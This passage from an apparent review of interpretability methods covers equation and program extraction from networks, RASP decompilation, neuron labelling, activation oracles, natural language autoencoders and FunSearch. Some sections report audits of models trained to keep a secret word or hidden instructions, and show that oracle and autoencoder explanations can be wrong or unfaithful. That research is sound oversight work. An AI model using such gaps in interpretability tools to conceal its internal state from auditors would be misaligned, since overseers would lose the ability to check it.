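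They report stable long-term predictions and say they found "a new and hitherto unknown physics model" in each case, even for well-known systems. The predictions are useful, but they are weak evidence of new physics. As Gao and colleagues point out, infinitely many latent representations are equally valid for such a network, so an unfamiliar equation may be a known law written in other coordinates, or an approximation to that law.

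Engineers often already have good coordinates. Seabourne and Cicirello (2026), in *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems*, used data from a real double pendulum and an industrial robot with six joints. Their networks learn how mass is distributed, how potential energy depends on position, and how friction depends on position and speed, all of which a mechanical engineer would recognise. The friction term always removes energy from a moving machine and vanishes when the machine is still, so it can't represent gravity.

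For the robot, Seabourne and Cicirello then used a method based on SINDy to turn the learned parts into formulas, which remained accurate and were faster to compute. The formulas are easier to interpret than those of an autoencoder because their variables are joint angles and speeds. But the design can't represent friction that depends on the machine's past motion, such as the extra grip of a joint that has been at rest.

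## Translating transformers into programs

A program is a more natural way than equations to describe how a network sorts a list or copies a string, because these tasks take steps that should work for inputs of any length. Equations are better suited to systems like a pendulum or a robot arm, whose state can be described by a few changing numbers.

Automata suit recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time. A transformer instead processes all positions of a sequence at once, in a fixed number of layers. Each layer has an *attention* part, which computes a weighted average of information from other positions for each position, and a *feed-forward* part, which processes each position separately. The attention part usually contains several units, called heads, that each compute their own average.

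### A programming language for transformers

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. A program starts with the input symbols and their positions, and builds new sequences of the same length from them. *Elementwise* operations change each position separately, as the feed-forward part does. *Select* compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition, such as "both hold the same symbol". For each position, *aggregate* then averages the values at the positions selected for it. Together, select and aggregate correspond to an attention head.

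Suppose the values are 4, 8 and 3, and each position selects itself and everything before it:

| Position | Selects 4 | Selects 8 | Selects 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | no | no | 4 |
| Second | yes | yes | no | 6 |
| Third | yes | yes | yes | 5 |

To reverse a word in RASP, each position selects the one at the same distance from the other end. RASP can also count the selected positions, so if each position selects every position with the same symbol, the counts for "hello" are 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. RASP has no loops that run longer on longer inputs, because a transformer has the same number of layers for every input.

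The compiler in *Tracr* (2023) turns RASP programs into transformer weights. This gives researchers networks whose program they know, but a network built this way may be very different from a trained one. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that when Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer to reverse strings, its attention only partly matched the pattern in the RASP solution.

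### Transformers designed to be readable

One way around this problem is to restrict a transformer so that training can only produce something readable. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, trained transformers that convert directly into Python. Each attention head can only copy a value from a single position or count the positions that match a rule, and the feed-forward parts are lookup tables. Training works by small adjustments, which can't switch between all-or-nothing choices, so it starts with mixtures of the options and gradually sharpens each mixture until one option remains.

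On five of seven tasks, including sorting and reversing short strings, the programs got more than 99% of the output symbols right. One sorting program had about 300 lines and relied partly on rules of thumb, such as making a 1 more likely near the start of the output if the input contained a 1. Ordinary transformers did better on most tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from a newer restricted design, the Discrete Transformer.

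Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) repeated the experiments and found that accuracy per symbol can also hide wrong answers (*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*). Their best initial program for ranking symbols by frequency got 82.9% of the symbols right but only 16.5% of the complete answers. Another program, which counts how often each symbol occurs, was perfect on its test set but failed on an input of seven 4s. Reading the code showed that the program counted to seven correctly, but its list of possible answers stopped at six because no training example had needed a seven. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and trained five new networks, all of which were right on all 335,922 possible inputs.

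Code that people can read may still be too long to understand. The frequency-ranking programs have more than 2,000 lines each. Given the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, one of them returned 4, 4, 1 instead of 4, 3, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a single step. The program had correctly counted four 4s, but this count lowered the score for putting a 3 in second place by 8.6 and for a 4 by only 1.4. They could explain individual mistakes this way but did not work out the whole ranking algorithm.

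### Decompiling an ordinary transformer

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs from transformers without restricting the networks. They used small transformers with the architecture of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, and trained them in the usual way.

Layer normalisation is the first obstacle. At several points, a transformer rescales the numbers x at each position by subtracting their mean and dividing by their spread:

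(x − mean) ÷ √(variance + ε) × γ + β

Here γ and β are trained weights, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The variance depends on everything the position contains, so the division entangles contributions from different sources. Huang and colleagues replace it with multiplication by a constant, γ′:

(x − mean) × γ′ + β

They call this the linear layer-norm assumption. It holds if the replacement hardly changes the network's answers. The decompilation also fails where the assumption does.

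With the division removed, the rest of the network can be multiplied out. An attention score is the product of a *query* from the position that gathers information and a *key* from the position that supplies it. In the first layer, the query and key are each the sum of a symbol part and a position part, so their product has four terms: symbol with symbol, symbol with position, position with symbol, and position with position. Each term becomes a select line in D-RASP, a version of RASP that uses weighted averages as transformers do.

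Every such line contains a matrix with a row or column for each symbol or position, so a person can look up how strongly a 9 attends to a 10. The rows and columns of the original weights stand for unnamed internal numbers. Huang and colleagues proved that the program gives the same outputs as the network if the layer-norm assumption holds exactly.

The exact program is usually far too long to read. For example, a network with four layers of four heads starts with two variables, symbol and position. In each layer, every head makes a new version of every variable, which multiplies their number by five. Splitting the feed-forward part into one operation per variable then doubles that number. Each layer therefore has ten times as many variables as the one before, and each of its heads needs a select line for every pair of them.

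| Layer | Variables at the start | Select lines | Aggregate lines | Elementwise lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,600 | 80 | 100 |
| 3 | 200 | 160,000 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 16,000,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

Another 20,000 lines turn the variables into scores for the possible answers, and two more complete the calculation, for a total of 16,201,616 lines. By the same count, the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, would need about 6 × 10³² lines.

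To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues use *causal pruning*. They attach an adjustable gate to each connection in the network. Closing the gate replaces the information passing through it with a constant. They then train the gates to minimise

(difference from the original network's outputs) + λ × (number of connections kept)

A larger λ gives a shorter but less faithful program, so trying many values produces a Pareto front of length and faithfulness. Pruning starts with connections between whole heads and feed-forward parts, continues with individual paths through the network, and ends with the pairs of variables in the select lines. Most connections disappear early, so there is no need to write out the full program.

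The remaining matrices and functions still contain trained numbers. Where possible, the method replaces them with *primitives* from a prepared library, such as "select the same symbol" or "select the previous position". This worked for 34% of select operations, 30% of operations that produce scores and 19% of feed-forward operations. The others keep their trained numbers, and a person has to interpret them, for instance by looking at a heat map of the matrix.

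Decompilation counts as successful if the program matches the network on at least 90% of inputs. A match requires the same prediction at every position scored during training. For a 50-symbol answer with independent errors, the program must therefore agree with the network on about 99.8% of individual symbols. A successful program may still differ from the network on up to one input in ten, although the average match was 95%.

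### From 16 million lines to three

The network with 16,201,616 lines had learned to find the most frequent character in a string. After pruning, its program had three lines:

1. Average the symbols over all positions, giving each position the same weight.
2. Use each symbol's share of the total as its score.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities, from which the highest gives the answer.

For "abbc", ignoring the start and end markers, the shares are 0.25 for a, 0.5 for b and 0.25 for c, so the answer is b. The program from a one-layer network trained on the same task had only 56 lines before pruning, and pruning reduced it to the same three lines. The program also explains why the network can handle strings longer than those in its training data, because repeating "abbc" thirty times leaves the shares unchanged.

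A network that copies lists without repeated symbols had a slightly longer program. One step labels each position with the symbol before it. Another finds the position whose label matches the latest symbol in the output and copies the symbol at that position. If the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has just written 23, the position labeled 23 contains 6, so the network writes 6 next. This would not work if 23 appeared twice, because two positions would match. Researchers had already found this mechanism, called an *induction head*, by studying transformers manually, but the method recovered it automatically.

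### Programs and longer inputs

*Length generalization* is the ability to handle inputs longer than those in training. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150, keeping the best network for each task. They used 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules.

| Tasks | Handled longer inputs? | Networks | Decompiled |
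|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | no | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | no | 3 | 0 |

Earlier researchers had conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks with short RASP programs. The results support the stronger claim that the networks which generalise have often learned such a program.

The test may account for part of this pattern, though. A program had to match its network on inputs of up to 150 symbols. Networks that don't generalize to longer inputs give erratic answers on some of these, and such answers rarely have a short description. Huang and colleagues checked this with six networks that were almost perfect at training lengths but failed on long inputs. When they required a match only at training lengths, they could decompile three of the six. For the other three, replacing layer normalisation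 still ruined the outputs, so even these networks' correct answers seem to come from a more complicated process.

The method failed to decompile five formal-language networks that did generalise. One of them checked brackets nested up to three deep. It was perfect on long inputs, and Huang and colleagues decompiled the networks for depths of two, four and twelve, so this one had probably learned something similar that the method missed. Across ten copies of a network trained from different random starting points, generalisation also corresponded closely, but not perfectly, to successful decompilation. On one copying task all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled, while on a task that interleaves three majority votes, two could be decompiled although none generalised.

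Each of these networks learned a single, precisely defined task. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be a simple RASP program, because its training data include grammar, facts about the world and much else. They find it more plausible that language models contain short programs for particular jobs, and note that real models have induction heads. Weiss and colleagues likewise did not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP.

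### Turning recurrent networks into Python

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a program that does a similar job for recurrent networks. It searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly, then looks for structure in the network's internal numbers. If they take only the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, these equal 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5. MIPS can then replace the values with these whole numbers and use symbolic regression to find how each step changes them.

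In a network that added binary numbers, the internal states formed four clusters, which stored the current digit of the answer and the carry as two bits. MIPS found that the new digit is 1 when one or three of the carry and the two input digits are 1, and that the new carry is 1 when at least two of them are. This is the carrying method children learn for decimal numbers. Michaud and colleagues used the verification tool Dafny to prove that the extracted program correctly adds binary numbers of any length.

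MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo failed. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 when it had to write a program from examples. Much stronger language models have since replaced it, so the comparison is now mostly of historical interest. The 62 tasks include only those that a recurrent network could learn perfectly, because Michaud and colleagues discarded the rest.

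The type of network affects which programs researchers can find. MIPS recovered a program for the parity of all the bits read so far from a recurrent network, which can store one bit and flip it at each 1. A transformer has no loop in which to do this, and the one that Huang and colleagues trained on parity made mistakes even at the input lengths used in training. For majority votes, the transformer could average its input, but MIPS failed because the recurrent network kept its running total in continuous values that MIPS could not convert to whole numbers.

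### Replacing networks with verified code

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the much more ambitious proposal to use neural networks to discover algorithms but not to run them. They argue that networks are powerful because they learn well. Training can improve millions of weights a little at a time, while a search through possible Python programs can't make such gradual improvements. Once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary software could run it just as efficiently. People would specify what the software must and must not do, AI would write the code and a proof that it meets the specification, and secure hardware would refuse to run anything without a valid proof. A simple program can check a proof, so people wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote it.

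The binary adder is a small but complete example. Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues trained a network, extracted its algorithm and proved the code correct. But addition has an exact specification, and nobody has written one for "give good medical advice" or "do not deceive the user". AI has become far better at finding machine-checked proofs since 2023, but a proof's usefulness still depends on the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with goals that are easier to specify, such as preventing access to a computer without a valid password.

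Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that the replacement should not reduce performance also assumes that the network's knowledge fits into manageable code. They describe the inner workings of language models as too messy for easy verification, which is why they want to convert them. When Tan and colleagues replaced parts of a language model with formulas, its predictions got worse. A program that reproduced every weight would avoid this loss but would be no easier to verify than the network.

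Verification can be slow even for tiny programs. Lee and colleagues used an automatic solver to check one of their transformer programs. The solver took about 100 minutes for inputs of length seven. It had not finished length eight after eight hours, so they ran the program on every input of that length instead.

### Whether a network has one program

Two correct programs for the same network can look very different. Michaud and colleagues trained a network to add the last five numbers in a list, and MIPS first produced code with starting values such as 198, −11 and 483. After MIPS simplified the network's internal coordinates, the code just stored the last five numbers and added them. A change of coordinates similarly turned unfamiliar equations into the Lorenz system.

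Networks can also differ in the calculation itself, as they do for modular addition, which works like the hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that small networks trained on this task learn at least two methods, which they called the clock and the pizza. Both methods place the numbers around a circle, with number a at angle θₐ.

The clock method adds the angles, using products such as

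cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b

On a twelve-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, where the 2 is.

The pizza method instead finds the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. For 9 and 5, the midpoint lies in the direction of 7 o'clock. For 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, it is at 1 o'clock, directly opposite 7. The midpoint of every pair that adds up to 2 lies on the line through 1 and 7, so the line identifies the answer, like a straight cut across a pizza. The distance of the midpoint from the centre is |cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2)|, which is zero when the numbers are opposite each other. For example, the midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre, which lies on every line and so can't identify the answer. With a prime number of hours, no two numbers are exactly opposite. Networks also use several circles with the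 numbers in different orders, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not nearly opposite on another.

A formula fitted only to the final answers would be the same for both methods. MIPS, which uses networks' internals, extracted a program for repeated addition modulo 3 but failed for every modulus from 4 to 8.

Huang and colleagues also found that networks for the same task sometimes gave different programs. Their ten networks for finding the most frequent character all gave the same program, but seven networks that copied strings with unique pairs of neighbouring symbols gave four different ones. The result for a single network was fairly stable when they varied the strength of pruning. The programs were identical for 10 of 21 networks, and for 17 of the 21 the alternatives only added or removed parts of the selected network structure.

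It may be possible to tell whether two networks share an algorithm without extracting it. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its entries. They made 100 networks from each program and measured how well a linear transformation could convert one network's internal values into another's. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the sorting programs averaged 0.43 with each other but 0.01 with the counting programs, although all the networks were at least 96% accurate.

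The difference matters for predicting when a particular network will fail, because small errors inside a pizza network are most likely to change the answer when the two numbers are nearly opposite on several of its circles. If the goal is only correct modular addition, either method works, and so does a one-line program written without studying the network.

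## Describing what a model has learned in natural language

A language model may respond to surprise in a headline. Nobody has written a short program that detects surprise, but an English sentence can describe such a pattern in a few words. Since 2023, researchers have mostly used another language model to turn these descriptions into testable predictions.

### Labelling neurons and features

When a language model reads a text, each neuron produces a number, its *activation*, at every token (a word or part of a word). Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label the neurons of the older GPT-2:

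1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with one neuron's activations and writes a short label for what activates the neuron.
2. GPT-4 then receives only the label and some other passages, and predicts the activation at each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a perfect label scores 1 and a useless one about 0.

This test is called *simulation scoring*. The team labelled all 307,200 neurons, and just over 1,000 of the labels scored at least 0.8. According to OpenAI's announcement, scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its labels, and when a more capable model wrote the labels. GPT-4's labels were still worse than those written by people.

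Many labels were too broad. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" has high recall, because it covers every activation, but low precision, because it also covers phrases like "bus stop".

Simulation scoring can miss that a label is too broad. Suppose a neuron activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", but its label is just "stop". In a 100-word test passage where five of six "stop"s follow "don't" or "won't", the label predicts six activations, five of them correctly, and the correlation is 0.91. In 1,000 words where only two of 20 "stop"s do, the correlation is 0.31. A label that is far too broad can therefore get a high score if most test passages come from text that activates the neuron.

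*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* applied two harder tests to GPT-4's labels for neurons. One checks whether a neuron activates on all the texts that its label covers and on no others. The other intervenes on the neuron to check whether it affects how the model handles the labeled concept. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect.

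Neurons are hard to label partly because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites a model's activations in terms of thousands of new features, only a few of which can be active at once. Each feature tends to correspond to one concept, which makes it easier to label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) gives guidelines for writing labels that hold across a wider range of the texts that activate a feature. In newer tests, a model must also use the label to separate passages that activate the feature from passages that don't, which penalises labels that are too broad.

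### Asking questions about activations

A label describes one feature across many texts, but an auditor may want to know what a model is representing at a particular moment. In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, which trains a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained such models on a wider mix of tasks in *Activation Oracles* (2025).

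An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine, the target. The question contains placeholder tokens, one for each activation vector (the list of numbers that the target computes at one token). After the oracle's second layer, the program adds the target's vector v to the oracle's own vector h at the placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. The addition always has the same length as h, so only the direction of v carries information.

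The training data contained about a million examples. Some were questions about hidden instructions that the target had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In most, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations, a task for which any text supplies the correct answers.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with planted secrets. In one test, each of 20 models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. In another, the researchers trained models on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave the model only a name and asked the oracle for facts such as the person's favourite food. It was right about 14% of the time for the open models, up from about 5% without oracle training, and 35% of the time for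 Claude Haiku 3.5. The facts were not in the text, so the improvement suggests that the oracle got some information from the activations. But most of its answers were wrong, and it often guesses when it has little information.

A reader's correct answer may come from the text alone. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested LatentQA-style readers on common facts, such as the currency of a country named in the text. On Llama 3.1, the reader and an ordinary copy of the model that saw only the text were each right 64% of the time. On Ministral, the text-only model was right 68% of the time and the reader 61%.

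They also wrote three sets of invented biographies. In one, names were a clue to attributes such as country of origin. In another, they shuffled the attributes, and in the last they made up the attributes as well as the people. They trained Llama on each set and tested it with a reader that had not seen the biographies. Averaged over six attributes, the results were:

| Biographies | Reader given activations | Model given only the text |
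|---|---|---|
| Names give clues | 33% | 15% |
| Attributes shuffled | 4% | 1% |
| Attributes made up | 0% | 0% |

Li and colleagues then reversed the experiment, training the reader but not the target on made-up biographies. A faithful reader would have scored zero, because the target had not been trained on these facts. The reader instead got 27% right on average, so it was outputting facts from its own training as if they came from the target.

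Karvonen and colleagues also shuffled the attributes in their biographies, so their 14% suggests that broader training helped, although the two datasets were not identical.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested an oracle on identical text preceded by different context. They gave a model pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact. From the model's written reasoning, they took 54 neutral fragments that appeared in both cases, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle classified both versions the same way in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified the missing fact. The activations at those fragments may not have contained that information, in which case no method could have recovered it from them.

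Other failures are harder to excuse. When asked to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem, the oracle kept answering 10 or 12, even when the correct answer was 138 or −8,369. Across 77 questions about a model's reasoning, 49.4% of the oracle's answers were vague or generic. When asked why a model was about to change course, the oracle gave a correct and specific answer about 10% of the time. This fell to about 5% once the researchers removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text.

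The oracle did detect a slight artificial push towards talking like a pirate before the change showed in the model's output. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the study, recommends repeating every test without the activations to identify answers that come from the oracle's own knowledge.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training questions by splitting a model's reasoning in two and asking the oracle about the second part, given only activations from the first. With this and other changes, the oracle's score on a new benchmark rose from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance, though they describe the gains in capability as marginal.

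Repeating a question is an easy way to filter out bad answers. On the secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and kept the result only if at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the questions, with 94.3% of the answers correct. Out of 100 questions, the filter keeps about 18 correct answers and one wrong one. It discards more than half of the correct answers and nearly all the wrong ones.

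### Translating activations into text and back

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, which are scarce for a model's internal states. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training two models together. One describes an activation vector in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. The R² of the reconstruction measures success. Training first on text summaries written by Claude brings R² to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

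The descriptions helped Anthropic find a fault in the training data of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model began to write it, so the researchers suspected the training data and found prompts translated into English alongside answers left in the original language. In another test, they edited a description to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", converted the edit back into numbers and added it to the model's activations. The model changed its rhyme about half the time, so the description had captured something that influenced the output.

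*How robust are natural language autoencoders* cites figures for the Opus 4.6 system in which 64% of claims about the text's general themes were plausible, but only 24% of claims about specific details were. The same study trained the method on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, using deliberately false summaries written by Claude in the first stage. The resulting system reached an R² of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one that started from honest summaries, yet 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even with honest summaries, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

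One likely reason is that the false summaries still quoted the last word of the text correctly. A system trained on only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the end of the text, reached 0.67. The experiment used a small model and less data than Anthropic did, but it shows that an almost entirely false description can still be good enough for reconstruction.

### From features to hypotheses about the world

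Researchers can also use a network's features to learn about the subject of its data. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) introduced HypotheSAEs, a method for finding properties of a text that predict an outcome.

One dataset came from the website Upworthy, which randomly showed readers one of two headlines for the same article and recorded which got more clicks. An existing model turned each headline into 1,536 numbers, and a sparse autoencoder converted these into features. Sparse regression on 8,800 training pairs then picked the 20 features that best predicted which headline got more clicks.

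GPT-4o labelled each feature by comparing headlines that activated it strongly with headlines that activated it weakly. One headline that strongly activated a feature ended "What They Found Was A Big Surprise." GPT-4o labelled that feature "mentions being surprised or shocked", which gives the hypothesis that such headlines attract more clicks.

To test the label, a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, marked which headlines in 4,400 held-out pairs fitted it, without seeing the feature's activations. Headlines that mentioned surprise won 16 percentage points more often than those that didn't. The effect remained significant in a regression that included all 20 hypotheses, with a threshold of 0.0025 (0.05 ÷ 20) to allow for the number of tests.

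Of the 20 hypotheses about headlines, 15 passed, as did 45 of the 60 across all three datasets, which also included restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress. But a hypothesis can pass and still predict little. The surprise hypothesis alone scored 0.56, and all 20 together scored 0.69, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test also doesn't show that surprise causes clicks, because Upworthy randomised whole headlines, and those that mention surprise may differ in other ways from the headlines they were tested against.

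Movva and colleagues proved how much predictive power a feature can lose when a label replaces it. They define *separation* as the difference in average outcome between texts with and without a property. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the separations of the feature and its label differ by at most

(1 − the lower of recall and precision) ÷ (the lower of the two shares of texts without the property)

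Suppose a feature has a separation of 0.30, 95% of texts lack it, and 95% don't fit its label. If recall and precision are both 90%, the bound is 0.1 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.11, so the label's separation is at least 0.19. If precision is only 60%, the bound is 0.42, and the label might not predict anything.

HypoGeniC, a method published by Zhou and colleagues in 2024, asks a language model for hypotheses directly from labelled examples, without using features, much as other programs ask for equations. It then uses the examples that these hypotheses get wrong to prompt new ones. In the comparison by Movva and colleagues, 20 of its 60 hypotheses passed. On restaurant reviews, it predicted ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, but partly with hypotheses such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which adds little to the fact that unhappy customers give low ratings. HypotheSAEs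 found more specific patterns, including mentions of food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

The position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that sparse features are most useful for listing concepts nobody has thought of, and that many other methods can act on a concept researchers already have in mind. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) lets researchers account for background variables when selecting features. In the headline data, this could help separate the effect of surprise from the effects of other variables, such as an article's topic. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) has AI agents propose and test hypotheses in repeated rounds. The agents use code to measure properties such as text length and a language model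 to measure properties such as tone.

### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it tested so many points in the brain without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining networks have a similar problem.

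Researchers replaced the trained weights of BERT, a language model, with random ones and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some internal values still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations did better than guessing. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so a classifier can often recover information that the network has never learned to use. Other researchers have found seemingly meaningful sparse features in random networks. A natural-language label can therefore predict activations well without describing anything the network learned in training.

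The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network and check whether the trained network gives a clearly stronger result. If there are 20 copies and the trained network beats them all, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Researchers can also randomise just one part of the network or shuffle the data's labels, depending on which alternative explanation they want to rule out.

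This test is weak because beating a random network doesn't show that an explanation is correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes that researchers state which questions an explanation should answer, such as "does this feature activate here?" or "what changes if we switch it off?" The explanation's *risk* is the average gap between its answers and the network's. If even the best explanation of a given type has a high risk, that type can't describe the network well. Researchers should also report how much the explanation changes with different data or settings, and include all explanations that fit equally well.

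This problem affects HypotheSAEs less because its hypotheses describe headlines rather than the network. A hypothesis from a random network would still be useful if it predicted clicks on held-out data.

### How precise a sentence can be

Applying a natural-language description such as "mentions being surprised or shocked" takes judgment. Anyone can calculate a number from Newton's F = ma, but someone has to decide whether "You won't believe what happened next" fits the description, and the result is only a yes or no. When the description fails a test, the fault may lie with the description or with the model that applied it. The description also doesn't include the size of the effect, which comes from the data.

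Some sentences can be exact. "The current word is 'stop' and the previous word is 'don't' or 'won't'" leaves little to interpret, but it is really a short program written in English. Nobody knows how to write an equally exact description of surprise.

Movva and colleagues measured this imprecision on Wikipedia articles, using an outcome that depended on five categories they had chosen. HypotheSAEs beat the other methods they tried but recovered only two of the categories exactly. It proposed New York highways when the category was roads throughout the Northeast, and historical battles when the category was battles since 1800. The researchers scored both as related answers, whereas a symbolic regression program that returned 1/r instead of 1/r² would have found the wrong law.

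## Language models that write programs instead of distilling networks

HypoGeniC generated its hypotheses by prompting a language model, without analysing a network first. Researchers can obtain programs and equations the same way. The language model writes candidates, an automatic evaluator scores them on the problem itself, and the best ones become examples for the next round.

### FunSearch and the cap set problem

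Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced a version of this loop called FunSearch and tested it on the cap set problem. In this problem, a point is a list of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different points lie on a line if their numbers add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line, and the problem is to find the largest one.

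In two dimensions, the largest cap sets have four points, such as (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Adding (0,2) to this set, for example, would complete a line with (0,0) and (0,1). Mathematicians know the exact maximum size only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions, there are 6,561 points and far too many possible sets to try them all.

FunSearch looks for a short program that builds a large set:

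1. The researchers write an evaluator and a program skeleton. The skeleton takes the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. The evaluator counts the points in the finished set. Only the function that gives each point its priority can change, and at first it gives every point the same one.
2. FunSearch picks two earlier versions of this function and puts them in a prompt, the worse one first. It labels them version 0 and version 1 and adds an empty heading for version 2, which the language model fills in.
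3. The evaluator runs the new function. It discards any that crash, take too long or produce an invalid set, and scores the rest.
4. The scored functions go into a database that supplies the next prompt, with a preference for high scores and short code.

The database consists of separate "islands" that evolve independently, like the populations in PySR. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island. The main difference from PySR is that a language model makes the changes, so most are sensible code instead of random edits. The model, a Google system for writing code, had no special training for the problem and wrote about a million programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe the model made little use of information about the problem and mainly supplied varied, valid code with an occasional good idea.

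FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496. Only four of 140 runs found it. Checking the answer is much easier than finding it, because any two points lie on a line with exactly one other point. A computer only has to confirm, for each of the set's 130,816 pairs, that this third point is outside the set.

Reading the code also helped the researchers improve on FunSearch's first result. The *capacity* measures how fast cap sets grow with dimension. It is the highest value of c^(1/n), where c is the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions. FunSearch found a new way to combine small cap sets into large ones, which raised the proven lower bound on the capacity from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers noticed that the program treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and that rotating the coordinates within a group left the result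 unchanged. They then searched only for solutions with this kind of symmetry and raised the bound to 2.2202, a gain more than four times as large as the first. The capacity could still be as high as 2.756.

FunSearch also evolved a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. A standard rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that has room. The new rule does this only when the item would leave almost no gap, and otherwise chooses a bin with more space. This avoids small gaps that later items are unlikely to fill. In simulations with 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and the new rule used 0.03% more than that minimum.

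Romera-Paredes and colleagues say FunSearch suits problems with a fast evaluator, a score that rewards partial progress, and a part of the program that can be evolved separately. In 2023 they considered theorem proving out of reach because it was unclear how to score a partly successful proof. Language models have since become very good at proving theorems by other methods.

### Equations with fitted constants

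LLM-SR applies a similar loop to symbolic regression. *Deliberate Evolution* (Pang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how such systems work. The language model receives a description of the problem and an earlier equation with its error, then writes a new equation as code, leaving the constants open. For a damped spring, it might write a·exp(−b·t)·cos(c·t). A standard numerical optimiser called BFGS then finds a, b and c. It uses the slope of the error, and how that slope changes, to estimate which adjustment will reduce the error most, then makes that adjustment and repeats. The completed equation joins the population with its score.

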